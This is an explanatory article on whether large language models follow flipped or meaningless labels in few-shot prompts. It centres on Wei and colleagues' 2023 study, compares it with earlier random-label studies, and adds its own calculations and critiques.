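# Do only large language models override prior knowledge from examples in the prompt? The 2023 finding of Wei and colleagues and its tests

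## What is a semantic prior, and what would it mean to override one?

A language model does in-context learning when it performs a task from a few worked examples in its input, without any change to the model. If it is given several film reviews, each followed by the word "positive" or "negative", and then one more review, it will usually supply the fitting word. It may pick up from the examples which reviews go with which word. Or it may already associate praise with "positive" from its training text, and use the examples only to tell what kind of answer to give.

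When the labels in the prompt are correct, a model reaches the same answer whether it relies on its prior knowledge or on the examples. The answers differ when the labels are swapped, so that praise is labeled "negative". Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues reported in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, a Google Research paper from March 2023, that large models then follow the swapped labels while small models do not. They called this an emergent ability of scale. Researchers have since disputed whether size is the cause and whether the change is sudden or gradual.

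### Models, prompts and scale

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It calculates these probabilities using adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A model's size usually means its number of parameters. OpenAI's GPT-2 Large has 774 million, its GPT-3 has 175 billion, and the largest version of Google's PaLM has 540 billion.

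In pretraining, developers adjust a model's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text but has not been specially trained to follow requests. Many developers then add instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions. In a blog post about the 2023 paper, Jerry Wei and Zhou (2023) give the example of a question about the sentiment of "This movie is great", which the model learns to answer with "Positive". The labels in such training keep their ordinary meanings.

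The text that a model receives is its prompt. A demonstration is one input with its label, placed in the prompt as an example. Given $k$ demonstrations $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_k,y_k)$ and a new input $x$, researchers usually compare the probabilities of the permitted labels and take the highest as the model's answer:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{argmax}_{y \in C}\; P(y \mid x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k, x)$$

Here $C$ is the set of labels, such as "positive" and "negative". Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which $\hat{y}$ matches the true label. With two equally common labels, random guessing gives 50% accuracy, which is called chance.

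A model's semantic prior is what it learned in pretraining about which label word suits an input. The input-label mapping is the rule that links inputs to labels in the prompt's demonstrations. A model overrides its prior when the two conflict and it answers according to the mapping.

Jason Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a graph of performance against scale, performance stays near random guessing until some threshold, then rises well above it. Scale covers training computation, parameters and training data, which tend to grow together but need not. DeepMind's Chinchilla, for example, has a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor Gopher but took a similar amount of computation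 to train. The threshold can also differ between models. On a set of arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 rose above random guessing at 13 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA only at 68 billion. Jason Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower such thresholds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats their definition, along with the objection that the jump may come from the choice of metric.

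### One prompt with three sets of labels

The table below shows three versions of a short film-review prompt, all with the same reviews. In the prompt itself, "Input:" comes before each review and "Output:" before each label, and the text ends after the last "Output:". The last two rows give the answers of two imaginary models, one that uses only its semantic prior and one that uses only the demonstrated mapping.

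| Review in the prompt | Normal labels | Flipped labels | Unrelated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A warm, funny film with a terrific cast." | positive | negative | bar |
| "The plot is a mess and the jokes fall flat." | negative | positive | foo |
| "Two hours I would like to have back." | negative | positive | foo |
| "One of the loveliest films of the year." | positive | negative | bar |
| "I left the cinema smiling." | ? | ? | ? |
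| **Answer from the prior alone** | positive | positive | a guess |
| **Answer from the mapping alone** | positive | negative | bar |

The two models perform the same with normal labels. With "foo" and "bar", which have no bearing on films, the first model drops to chance and the second does as well as before. But these unrelated labels don't conflict with the prior, so a model might learn that praise goes with "bar" and still be unable to learn that praise goes with "negative". Only the flipped labels test this, because they contradict the prior.

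Researchers flip the labels in the demonstrations but score the model's answers against the true labels of the test inputs, so a model that follows the demonstrations gets low accuracy. As Jerry Wei and colleagues explain, a model that scores 80% with normal labels would score 20% if it reversed all its predictions, and a perfect model that followed the flipped labels would score 0%. If the first model ignored the flipped labels, it would still score 80%.

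Real models fall between these extremes, and a score near 50% is hard to interpret. The model may be following the prior on half the inputs and the mapping on the other half, or it may be giving every input the same label. In a task with balanced classes, a score clearly below 50% is much better evidence of an override.

### Do the labels in the demonstrations matter at all?

A year before the flipped-label paper, the evidence seemed to show that models make little use of the mapping. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in demonstrations with labels drawn at random from the label set. They used six language models, from GPT-2 Large to GPT-3, each with two methods. The "direct" method compares the probabilities of the labels given the input, as in the formula above. The "channel" method picks the label that makes the input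 most probable. They tested these twelve configurations on up to 26 datasets (16 classification and 10 multiple-choice), with 16 demonstrations in each prompt. Because of the cost, they ran GPT-3 and the 13-billion-parameter model on only six of the datasets.

Random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Prompts with random labels still generally did much better than prompts with no demonstrations. Changing the number of demonstrations from 4 to 32 made little difference to the gap between correct and random labels. The smallest loss, 0.1 to 0.9 points, was in MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 Large with extra training on in-context learning, so that training had, if anything, made the labels matter less.

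Min and colleagues then changed other parts of the demonstrations, one at a time, to find out why they helped if the pairing of inputs with labels mattered so little. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences from a news corpus lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most configurations. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered the direct models' scores by 5 to 16 points. They concluded that demonstrations mainly convey the format, the kind of input and the set of possible labels, and that a model "may ignore the task defined by the demonstrations" and use its prior instead. They wrote that, on a strict definition of learning, the models were not learning new tasks from the prompt.

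Individual results vary considerably around the averages. Random labels lowered the score of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, by nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news. Several of the direct models were also barely better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could hardly lower their scores there.

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, pressed this objection. They ran GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX on 17 classification datasets, with the direct method and 16 demonstrations, and varied the share of correct labels from 0% to 100% in steps of 25. To each set of results they fitted a straight line:

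$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

where $y$ is accuracy and $s$ the share of demonstrations with correct labels. The slope $\beta_1$ is their measure of sensitivity. Over all the datasets it came to 0.309 for GPT-J and 0.300 for GPT-NeoX, so going from entirely correct to entirely wrong labels cost about 30 points of accuracy. Individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero, where wrong labels helped a little, to 0.815 on a hate-speech dataset. Where sensitivity was under 0.1, the models could hardly do the task in the first place.

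Their second measure, the ground-truth label effect ratio, asks how much of the benefit of demonstrations depends on the labels being right:

$$\text{GLER} = \frac{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{random}}}{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{none}}}$$

The three terms are the accuracies with correct labels, with random labels and with no demonstrations, and the ratio is cut off at 0 and 1. Two models can have very different ratios on the same data. For film reviews, *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* reports in its full results that GPT-NeoX scores 88.26% with correct labels, 84.93% with random labels and 74.54% with no demonstrations, so its ratio is 0.24. The figures for GPT-J are 90.25%, 53.58% and 75.46%. GPT-J was less accurate with random labels than with no demonstrations, so its ratio is cut off at 1.

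These figures are noisy, however. In a two-label task, random labels should have about the same effect as labels that are exactly half correct, yet GPT-NeoX scored 84.93% with random labels and 70.80% with half-correct ones. Each score is an average over five draws of demonstrations, with a spread of more than 10 points.

Yoo and colleagues also found that more demonstrations made models more sensitive to wrong labels, while a more detailed description of the task in the prompt made them less sensitive. Across five models from 1.5 to 175 billion parameters, sensitivity generally rose with size up to GPT-J's 6 billion parameters and then levelled off. They had plausibly guessed that larger models would be less sensitive because they have more prior knowledge. The comparison covered only six datasets, with a single run of GPT-3, so it is weak evidence about the largest models.

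### Why random labels cannot settle the matter

Neither set of random-label results shows whether a model can override its prior, because random labels contain no rule to follow. In a two-label task, about half of the labels agree with the prior and half contradict it. A model that cannot learn from the mapping will answer by its prior, and a model that can may well do the same, because the demonstrations cancel out.

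Suppose an ideal reader starts out believing, at odds of 1,000 to 1, that the labels have their ordinary meaning rather than the reverse, and each demonstration doubles the odds in favour of the interpretation it fits. After sixteen random labels, eight correct and eight wrong, the odds are still 1,000 to 1, and the reader still calls praise "positive". After sixteen reversed labels, the odds have shifted by a factor of $2^{16}$, or 65,536, and now favour the reversed interpretation by about 66 to 1. A test with random labels would therefore not reveal that this reader can override a prior.

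Min and colleagues ran a test on nine of their datasets in which every label was wrong. GPT-J lost nearly 10 points in classification but kept 97% of the gain from demonstrations on multiple-choice questions. However, making every label wrong reverses the labels only when there are two of them. With three, the procedure picked one of the two wrong labels at random each time, so a cheerful poem might be labeled "negative" in one demonstration and "neutral" in the next. Two of the five classification datasets in this test had three labels. The multiple-choice questions had no fixed labels, so wrong answers to some of them could not establish a rule for the others.

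The tests by Yoo and colleagues come closer, since in their two-label datasets 0% correct means a full reversal. Even there, a model can score low just by giving nearly every input the label that is more common in the prompt. On a hate-speech dataset about race, Yoo and colleagues report that GPT-NeoX fell from 78.16% with correct labels to 23.68% with all labels wrong. The first score was the same over five draws of demonstrations, and together with the model's other score on that task, it is exactly what results from giving every comment the more common label. Reversing the labels made the other label more common in the prompt, and the model apparently switched to that label for nearly everything, which it could have done without connecting any comment to its label. Yoo and colleagues suspected such an effect and repeated the test on the unbalanced datasets with equal numbers of each label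 in the prompt. Average sensitivity was lower than before but still substantial, at 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J.

Film reviews avoid the problem, because positive and negative ones are about equally common. With every label reversed, GPT-NeoX's accuracy dropped from 88.26% to 70.67%, so it still mostly answered by the ordinary meaning of the words. GPT-J's accuracy dropped from 90.25% to 49.40%, and its macro-F1 was only 33.73%. Macro-F1 averages a score for each label, so it is low when a model neglects one of them, and a model gets about 33% by giving almost every review the same label. GPT-J's result therefore doesn't show a partial override, because the model had stopped using its prior but wasn't using the reversed mapping either.

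## What happened when Wei and colleagues flipped the labels?

The random-label studies did not show whether a model would follow a clear rule that contradicts its prior. Jerry Wei and colleagues tested this on tasks with two labels, where swapping the labels creates such a rule. They used equal numbers of demonstrations from each class, so a model given a fully flipped prompt could not default to the more common label, as it could with some of Yoo and colleagues' prompts. They tested 18 language models from five families to see whether size mattered.

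### Eighteen models in five families

| Family | Models | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | ada, babbage, curie, davinci | about 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion (estimates) |
| InstructGPT | text-ada-001, text-babbage-001, text-curie-001, text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 | not public |
| Codex | code-cushman-001, code-davinci-001, code-davinci-002 | not public |
| PaLM | PaLM-8B, PaLM-62B, PaLM-540B | 8, 62 and 540 billion |
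| Flan-PaLM | Flan-PaLM-8B, Flan-PaLM-62B, Flan-PaLM-540B | 8, 62 and 540 billion |

The first three families come from OpenAI. GPT-3 consists of base models, InstructGPT was trained further to follow instructions, and Codex specializes in computer code. PaLM is Google's family of base models, and Flan-PaLM is the instruction-tuned version.

The GPT-3 sizes are estimates because OpenAI had not said how large the models behind its paid service were. EleutherAI, an AI research group, estimated them by running the models on standard benchmarks and comparing their scores with those in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, which does give sizes. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a short text, ada scored 43.4% and the paper's 350-million-parameter model scored 43.6%. Davinci scored 78.1%, and the paper's 175-billion-parameter model scored 78.9%. EleutherAI considered the match suggestive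 but not conclusive.

Wei and colleagues did not have the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models, so they assumed that the models in each family get larger in the order listed. PaLM is the best family for studying size because its three models were trained on the same data with the same procedure and differ only in number of parameters.

Nobody can now repeat half of these runs. OpenAI announced that it would shut down all nine GPT-3 and InstructGPT models on January 4, 2024, according to an email that a user quoted in the company's forum thread *Old models are already gone*.

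### Six tasks with two labels

| Dataset | Question | Labels in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Is this film review favorable? | Positive Sentiment, Negative Sentiment |
| SUBJ | Is this sentence subjective or objective? | Subjective Sentence, Objective Sentence |
| QQP | Do these two questions ask the same thing? | Duplicate, Not a duplicate |
| FP (Financial Phrasebank) | Is this financial news good or bad? | Positive, Negative |
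| ETHOS | Is this online comment hate speech? | Hate Speech, Not Hate Speech |
| RTE | Does the second text follow from the first? | Entails, Does not entail |

The paper also uses a seventh dataset, TREC, in which the model sorts questions into six types. Wei and colleagues left it out of the flipping experiment because it has more than two classes. They also left out RTE for the PaLM models because 32 of its passages made the prompt too long for those models. That leaves five tasks for PaLM, although the caption of one PaLM chart says the averages cover six.

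Financial Phrasebank normally has a third label, for neutral news. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) keeps all three in a later flipped-label experiment on the same data. The full prompt in Wei and colleagues' appendix has 16 demonstrations labeled "Positive", 16 labeled "Negative" and none labeled neutral. Their paper doesn't explain how they reduced three classes to two. Every sentence in the printed prompt is plainly good or bad news, such as a rise or fall in profit, so they probably discarded the neutral sentences rather than labeling them positive or negative.

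Wei and colleagues dropped two further datasets, QNLI and WSC, after preliminary tests because even the largest models performed very weakly on them in many settings. QNLI asks whether a passage answers a question, and WSC asks whether a pronoun refers to a given noun. Dropping them makes sense, since a model has to be able to do a task before anyone can see it reverse its answers. But this only ensured that the largest models could do the remaining tasks, and the smaller ones sometimes couldn't.

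Even the correct labels in these datasets don't always match what a reader would expect. In the appendix prompts, the film-review fragment "feel a nagging sense of deja vu" is labeled positive, and "The rotten, nasty bastards!" is labeled not hate speech. A model's prior will sometimes conflict with such labels even when they haven't been flipped, so its accuracy with normal labels depends on both its prior and whatever it learns from the demonstrations.

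### How they built and scored the prompts

For each test item, Wei and colleagues drew a new set of demonstrations at random from the dataset's training examples, with 16 from each class. This keeps the result from depending on a single prompt. The prompt contained the 32 demonstrations and then the test input, in an "Input:" and "Output:" format, with no description of the task. Yoo and colleagues had found that a detailed description makes models less sensitive to wrong labels, so omitting one may have made it easier for models to override their prior knowledge.

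Wei and colleagues then swapped a randomly chosen share of the 32 labels, raising the share from 0% to 100%. At 25%, eight labels are wrong and 24 are right. At 50%, the labels are effectively random, the situation Min and colleagues had studied. Above 50%, most of the demonstrations support the reversed mapping, and at 100% all of them do.

Wei and colleagues scored the answers against the true labels throughout. If a model always adopts the mapping that most demonstrations support, its accuracy should therefore stay steady until half the demonstration labels are wrong and then fall below 50%.

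To save money, Wei and colleagues used only 100 test items per dataset, arguing that a variety of tasks and models mattered more than precise figures. With 100 items, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 percentage points. The margin for an average over six datasets is about 4 points, so the test can detect a large reversal but not a slight one.

### Large models fall far below chance

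Averaged over the tasks, larger models did better than smaller ones with normal labels, but the order changed when the labels were flipped. Text-davinci-002, the last of the InstructGPT models, fell from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all of them flipped. Jerry Wei and Zhou give almost the same figures in their blog post but attribute them to code-davinci-002, a Codex model. One of the two names must be a mistake, unless both models got the same scores.

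PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, presumably in the 540-billion-parameter version. Both 31% and 22.5% are well outside the margin of error around 50%, so random guessing can't explain them. Flan-PaLM's accuracy never fell below chance.

Small models' accuracy stayed fairly flat as the share of flipped labels rose, and often did not fall below 50% even when every label was wrong. Wei and colleagues consider this consistent with Min and colleagues' finding that random labels do little harm.

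The four GPT-3 models, including davinci, fell to about 50% and no lower. Wei and colleagues interpret this to mean that the flipped labels removed the models' prior knowledge but did not override it. They count all four as "small" because the models behaved alike, even though davinci has an estimated 175 billion parameters and PaLM-62B has about a third as many. So they use "small" partly to describe how a model behaved in the test.

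### How much of a reversal is it?

It is hard to compare these drops directly, because the models start from different accuracies. A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, puts them on a common scale. Suppose that a model reverses a share $f$ of its answers when the labels are flipped, and that it is equally likely to reverse right and wrong answers. If its normal accuracy is $a$, its accuracy $b$ with all labels flipped will be

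$$b = (1-f)\,a + f\,(1-a)$$

The first term covers the right answers that it leaves alone, and the second covers the wrong answers that become right when reversed. Solving for $f$ gives a normalized flip score:

$$f = \frac{a-b}{2a-1}$$

The score is the drop in accuracy divided by the drop that a perfect flip would cause. For text-davinci-002 it is $(0.903-0.225)/(2\times 0.903-1)$, or about 0.84, so the model behaved roughly as if it had reversed five answers out of six. The table compares text-davinci-002 with some imaginary models.

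| Model | Accuracy with normal labels | Accuracy with all labels flipped | Flip score |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 90.3% | 22.5% | 0.84 |
| Strong model, perfect flip | 90.3% | 9.7% | 1 |
| Strong model, ends at chance | 90.3% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Strong model, ignores the flip | 90.3% | 90.3% | 0 |
| Weak model, perfect flip | 55% | 45% | 1 |
| Weak model, ignores the flip | 55% | 55% | 0 |

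The paper's text doesn't give PaLM's starting accuracy. If it was between 80% and 95%, an accuracy of 31% after the flip gives a flip score between 0.82 and 0.71. So PaLM also reversed a large majority of its answers, though probably a smaller share than text-davinci-002 did.

The test reveals little about a model that barely does the task, as the two weak models show. One follows the flipped labels perfectly and the other ignores them, yet their final accuracies differ by only 10 points. With 100 test items, chance could easily produce or hide such a difference. At a normal accuracy of exactly 50%, the formula divides by zero, because reversing random guesses produces more random guesses.

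This problem affects the paper's small models, which Wei and colleagues say often do no better than guessing. They suggest the same explanation for the GPT-3 family, whose larger models also struggled to beat chance on many tasks. Even with correct labels, davinci only reached chance on QQP and RTE, where the largest InstructGPT and Codex models scored above 80%. Davinci therefore had no correct answers to reverse on those two tasks beyond what guessing would give.

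But Davinci's weakness doesn't fully explain its result. Suppose it scored 85% on the other four tasks. Its average with normal labels would be about 73%, and reversing every answer on those four would lower it to about 27%. An average of 50% would still mean it had reversed only half of the answers it could have.

Other models clearly resisted the flipped labels on tasks they could learn. On film reviews, text-curie-001 followed demonstrations with the unrelated labels "Foo" and "Bar" 74 percentage points more often than it followed flipped ones. So it can have followed the flipped labels on at most 26% of the reviews, although it had evidently learned to tell the two kinds of review apart.

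An average can also hide differences between tasks. A model that reverses every answer on three tasks and none on the other three may average 50%, the same as a model that guesses on all six. An average at chance, such as GPT-3's, therefore doesn't prove that a model has stopped using its prior on any particular task.

### Answers that are neither label

The models in this experiment did not always choose one of the two labels. On QQP, for example, a model occasionally tried to answer one of the questions instead of saying whether the two were duplicates. Wei and colleagues mention in a footnote that this happened particularly with small models.

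Answers that give neither label are wrong whichever way one scores the test, so they can lower a model's accuracy even if it never overrides its prior knowledge. If a model gives neither label on 20% of the items and guesses on the rest, it will score about 40%, which is below chance even though it hasn't followed the flipped labels.

This model would again score about 40% if the same answers were scored a second time, against flipped test labels. The two scores add up to 80%, the share of answers that used a permitted label. A model that followed the flipped labels would score much higher the second time. Wei and colleagues use this second kind of scoring when they compare flipped with unrelated labels, but their main results use only the first.

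Invalid answers make little difference to the large models' results. If text-davinci-002 were guessing whenever it gave a valid answer, more than half of its answers would have to be invalid for its accuracy to fall to 22.5%, and nothing in the paper suggests that. But invalid answers could plausibly explain why a small model's accuracy is slightly below 50%.

### Even small models flip on SUBJ

The contrast between large and small models varies by task. In Wei and colleagues' detailed results, it is clearest in the InstructGPT family and weaker in Codex and PaLM. It appears in many of the families on the financial news, hate speech and entailment datasets.

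On SUBJ, the dataset of subjective and objective sentences, every model's accuracy fell as the share of flipped labels rose. Wei and colleagues suspect that flipped labels are easier to follow on this task, even for a small model.

They don't explain what makes it easier, but the printed prompt suggests a possible reason. The sentences labeled "Subjective Sentence" come from film reviews, and most of those labeled "Objective Sentence" describe plots. One of the "objective" examples is "are they illusions, visions from the past, ghosts - or is it reality?" Few readers would call that objective unless they knew how the dataset worked. Reviews and plot summaries are easy to tell apart, but the label words fit them only loosely. A model may therefore have only a weak prior about which label goes with which kind of sentence, which would leave it little to override.

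An easy distinction alone would not be enough, because film reviews are also easy to sort and text-curie-001 mostly kept to the ordinary labels there. But the words "positive" and "negative" fit film reviews much more closely, which would explain the difference. One could check this by measuring how well each model labels the sentences without demonstrations. Wei and colleagues always gave 16 demonstrations per class in the flipping experiment.

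SUBJ also stands out in later work. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes further training in which arbitrary symbols replace the usual labels. It names SUBJ among the few datasets on which the resulting models follow flipped labels much better than chance. (Its scoring is the other way round, so a perfect flip gives 100%.) SUBJ is therefore easier to flip than other datasets, but ordinary instruction-tuned models didn't follow flipped labels much better than chance on any dataset in that study, including SUBJ.

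The exception affects how to read the averages because SUBJ makes up a sixth of each one, or a fifth for PaLM. If a small model lost 40 points on SUBJ and nothing elsewhere, its average would drop by about 7 points, or 8 in the PaLM family. On a chart, that would look like a slight general weakening of the prior, even though the model's behavior had changed on only one task.

The SUBJ result also limits what the experiment can show about small models in general. If small models can follow a reversed mapping on one task, they don't lack the ability altogether. Whether they use it may depend on how strongly the label words are associated with the inputs.

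### What Wei and colleagues concluded

Wei and colleagues concluded from the average results that overriding priors is "an emergent phenomena unlocked by model scaling". They stressed that this result was not guaranteed, since larger models presumably have stronger priors.

Wei and colleagues qualify their finding in the closing section, where they write that large models override their priors when given "enough flipped labels". The experiment can't determine how many are enough, because every prompt had 16 demonstrations per class and only the share of flipped ones varied. The paper also describes following reversed labels as a type of symbolic reasoning, in which a model treats a label as an arbitrary symbol and ignores its usual meaning. Wei and colleagues left open why larger models should be better at this.

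## Can models learn labels that have no meaning?

To follow flipped labels, a model has to learn the reversed mapping from the demonstrations and then apply it instead of the ordinary meaning of the label words. A small model that sticks to the ordinary labels may have failed at either step. Wei and colleagues tested the first step separately with the unrelated labels "Foo" and "Bar", which have no prior meaning to override.

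Frieda Rong had tried a similar idea in a 2021 article on GPT-3, replacing the label words with characters that are neither letters nor digits. Wei and colleagues credit Rong's work and extend it to more models and tasks. Their prompts again had 16 demonstrations per class by default. They also brought back TREC, the dataset with six types of question, and labeled the types Foo, Bar, Iff, Roc, Ket and Dal.

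### Small models lose more accuracy

Larger models did better with both normal and unrelated labels. Switching from normal to unrelated labels lowered accuracy considerably in small models but very little in large ones. Wei and colleagues conclude that small models rely mainly on what the label words mean, and that large models can learn from the demonstrations how inputs map to labels.

The result is more convincing because small models started closer to chance. On a task with two labels, where chance is 50%, a model that scores 60% can drop only 10 points before it reaches chance, while a model that scores 90% can drop 40.

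Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, is an exception. On many tasks it lost more accuracy than the smaller GPT-3 models, and Wei and colleagues could not explain why. It may have lost more than ada or babbage because it started with higher accuracy, but the largest models in other families also started higher and kept most of their accuracy.

Larger models also gained more from added demonstrations. Wei and colleagues tested this on PaLM, Codex and the three smaller GPT-3 models, leaving out davinci and InstructGPT to save money.

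### Only some tasks need a large model

The effect of size was clearest on RTE, where a model decides whether one text follows from another, and on ETHOS, the hate-speech dataset. These results come from prompts with eight demonstrations per class. On RTE, PaLM-8B and PaLM-62B were near chance, and only PaLM-540B did well. On ETHOS, PaLM-62B was already much more accurate than PaLM-8B. Code-cushman-001 and code-davinci-001 were near chance on both datasets, while code-davinci-002 scored above 80%.

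A model doesn't need to be very large to learn arbitrary labels when the task is easy. On SST-2, SUBJ, TREC and the financial news dataset, even small models could beat chance without many demonstrations. Text-ada-001, the smallest InstructGPT model, labeled 80% of SST-2's film reviews correctly when the labels were "Foo" and "Bar". In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters learn such labels from at most twelve demonstrations.

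Davinci was at chance on RTE even with normal labels, so a low score with unrelated labels doesn't always mean that the labels are the problem.

### Other labels and other prompts

Wei and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the words "Foo" and "Bar". They gave code-davinci-002 numbers, letters and names of fruit as labels, with each pair in both orders, and tested it on up to 250 items per dataset. Its accuracy mostly stayed about the same, and normal label words had no consistent advantage.

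They also tried six prompt formats, such as an arrow between input and label or a dialogue between a student and a teacher. Code-davinci-002's mean accuracy ranged from 77.9% to 87.7% across them.

These two checks cover only the largest Codex model, and smaller models were more sensitive to the prompt. In a separate test on three datasets, Wei and colleagues replaced "Input" and "Output" with words that describe the task, such as "Review" and "Sentiment". The smaller code-cushman-001 got worse on all three, while code-davinci-002 hardly changed. Wei and colleagues suggest that such words make a small model more likely to use its prior knowledge instead of learning the mapping.

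Later studies found that "Foo" and "Bar" are not entirely neutral:

- Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, had Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B sort points on a plane into two classes. Predictions flipped when they swapped the two words between the classes. A model with no preference for either word would have kept sorting the points in the same way.
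- de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?*, tested models that take both images and text. After a single demonstration with one of the two words, Ministral 3 8B gave the other word a 48.9% probability of being the next label, and Qwen 3.5 9B gave it 23.3%. With the invented words "Rud" and "Baz" the figure was 0%, and accuracy was better too.

Programmers often use "foo" and "bar" together as placeholder names, so a model may have learned from its training text that one follows the other. This could make the labels harder to learn, especially for a model that learns little from the demonstrations. But this association is much weaker than the one between praise and the word "positive".

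Small models readily adopt nonsense words as answers. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave base models of at most 8 billion parameters eight descriptions of animals, labeled at random with "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb". The models then put 42% to 67% of their probability on these five words and less than 0.2% on "dog", the correct answer. Because the labels were random, there was no mapping to learn. So when a small model scores at chance with unrelated labels, it has probably picked up the new words but not which inputs they go with.

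### Does the model learn more than a shallow pattern?

In another check, Wei and colleagues used two film-review datasets, SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes, taking the demonstrations from one and the test items from the other. The labels were "Foo" and "Bar". The table shows the accuracy of four InstructGPT models.

| Demonstrations | Test reviews | text-ada-001 | text-babbage-001 | text-curie-001 | text-davinci-001 |
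|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 80% | 91% | 94% | 93% |
| SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes | 54% | 63% | 90% | 93% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | SST-2 | 44% | 61% | 90% | 92% |

A model that has learned that "Bar" goes with praise should be able to label film reviews from either source. The two larger models could, but the two smaller ones lost 26 to 36 points, which suggests that they had learned something narrower, perhaps a resemblance in wording or style. Wei and colleagues caution that small models might have the same trouble with normal labels.

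In their next test, they replaced a share of the input words in each prompt with other words from the same prompt, so "terrific" might become "plot". Small models generally fell to chance when 25% to 50% of the words had been replaced. Large models declined steadily and usually reached chance at 75% to 100%. With every word replaced, even code-davinci-002 and PaLM-540B did no better than chance on almost every dataset.

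The models therefore had to use the meaning of the inputs to learn the labels. With unrelated labels, a model gets no help from the label words, but pretraining has already enabled it to distinguish praise from complaint. It only has to link this distinction to two new words, which is much easier than learning the distinction from 32 examples.

TREC was the exception, and Wei and colleagues could not explain why. One possible reason is that its question types depend heavily on words such as "who" and "where". If "who" becomes the same odd word throughout a prompt, a model can still match questions that begin with it.

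### Sorting lists of numbers

Lists of numbers have no familiar distinction of this kind. Wei and colleagues generated a linear classification problem for each test item, as follows:

1. Draw a list of $N$ random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 to serve as coefficients, $a = (a_1, \dots, a_N)$, and a second list $p$ to set the threshold.
2. Calculate the threshold $t = a_1p_1 + \dots + a_Np_N$.
3. Draw 16 random points $x$ for which $a_1x_1 + \dots + a_Nx_N$ is above $t$, and 16 for which it is not. Label the two groups with "Foo" and "Bar".
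4. Draw one more random point and ask for its label.

The prompt includes the points and their labels but not $a$ or $t$. In two dimensions, for example, the coefficients $(200, 100)$ and the point $p = (500, 400)$ give a threshold of $200 \times 500 + 100 \times 400 = 140{,}000$.

| Point | $200x_1 + 100x_2$ | Label | $x_1 + x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (700, 300) | 170,000 | Bar | 1,000 |
| (300, 900) | 150,000 | Bar | 1,200 |
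| (600, 100) | 130,000 | Foo | 700 |
| (200, 800) | 120,000 | Foo | 1,000 |
| (650, 200) | 150,000 | ? | 850 |

The last point should get the label "Bar". Adding the two numbers isn't enough to work this out, as the final column shows. The first and fourth points have the same sum but different labels, and the last point has a lower sum than the fourth, which is a "Foo". A model has to give the first number more weight.

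With 16 numbers per point, code-davinci-002 beat chance by 19 percentage points, and the smaller Codex models beat it by at most 9. Wei and colleagues conclude that "successfully performing high-dimensional linear classification emerges with model scale".

Wei and colleagues are more cautious in their appendix, because the three PaLM models did about equally well despite their different sizes. They acknowledge that size alone doesn't necessarily produce the ability, and that code-davinci-002 must differ from the smaller Codex models in some other relevant way. They don't mention this in the abstract or conclusion. Only size varies among the PaLM models, unlike the Codex models, so the PaLM result should count for more. But the limit on prompt length meant that PaLM was tested only on points with up to eight numbers, and all three models could classify these. The smaller Codex models fell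 to chance only at about 16 numbers, so a difference between the PaLM models might have appeared on harder problems.

The gap within the Codex family is also uncertain. With 100 test items, the difference between 69% and 59% could be due to chance.

A more basic problem is that a model can beat chance without learning the coefficients. The procedure appears to make all of them positive, so points with larger numbers tend to fall above the threshold. One can estimate how well a model would do by simply adding up the numbers. If the coefficients are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the angle $\theta$ between them and a list of equal coefficients is given roughly by

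$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{E[a_i]}{\sqrt{E[a_i^2]}} = \frac{1/2}{\sqrt{1/3}} \approx 0.87$$

where $E$ stands for the average. The angle is about 30 degrees. If both thresholds lie near the middle of the points, the two rules disagree on about 30/180, or one sixth, of them. Adding up the numbers would then give about 83% accuracy, well above code-davinci-002's 69%.

The 16-number prompt in the paper's appendix supports this. A rule that labels a point "Bar" when its numbers add up to more than 7,200 is correct for 28 of the 32 demonstrations and for the test item.

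Code-davinci-002 also did better than chance with 64 numbers per point. Thirty-two demonstrations are too few to determine 64 coefficients, so it probably relied on such a shortcut. None of the language models did better than a support vector machine, a standard classification algorithm that Wei and colleagues ran for comparison.

To look more closely at what models learn from such problems, Zhao and colleagues gave them 128 labeled points on a plane and asked them to label every point on a 50-by-50 grid. Larger models tended to be more accurate on new points, and a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama was often the worst. But even when a straight line separated the two classes, every model's answers, including GPT-4o's, formed ragged patches. Greater accuracy therefore didn't mean a model had found the simple rule behind the labels.

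### Task recognition and task learning

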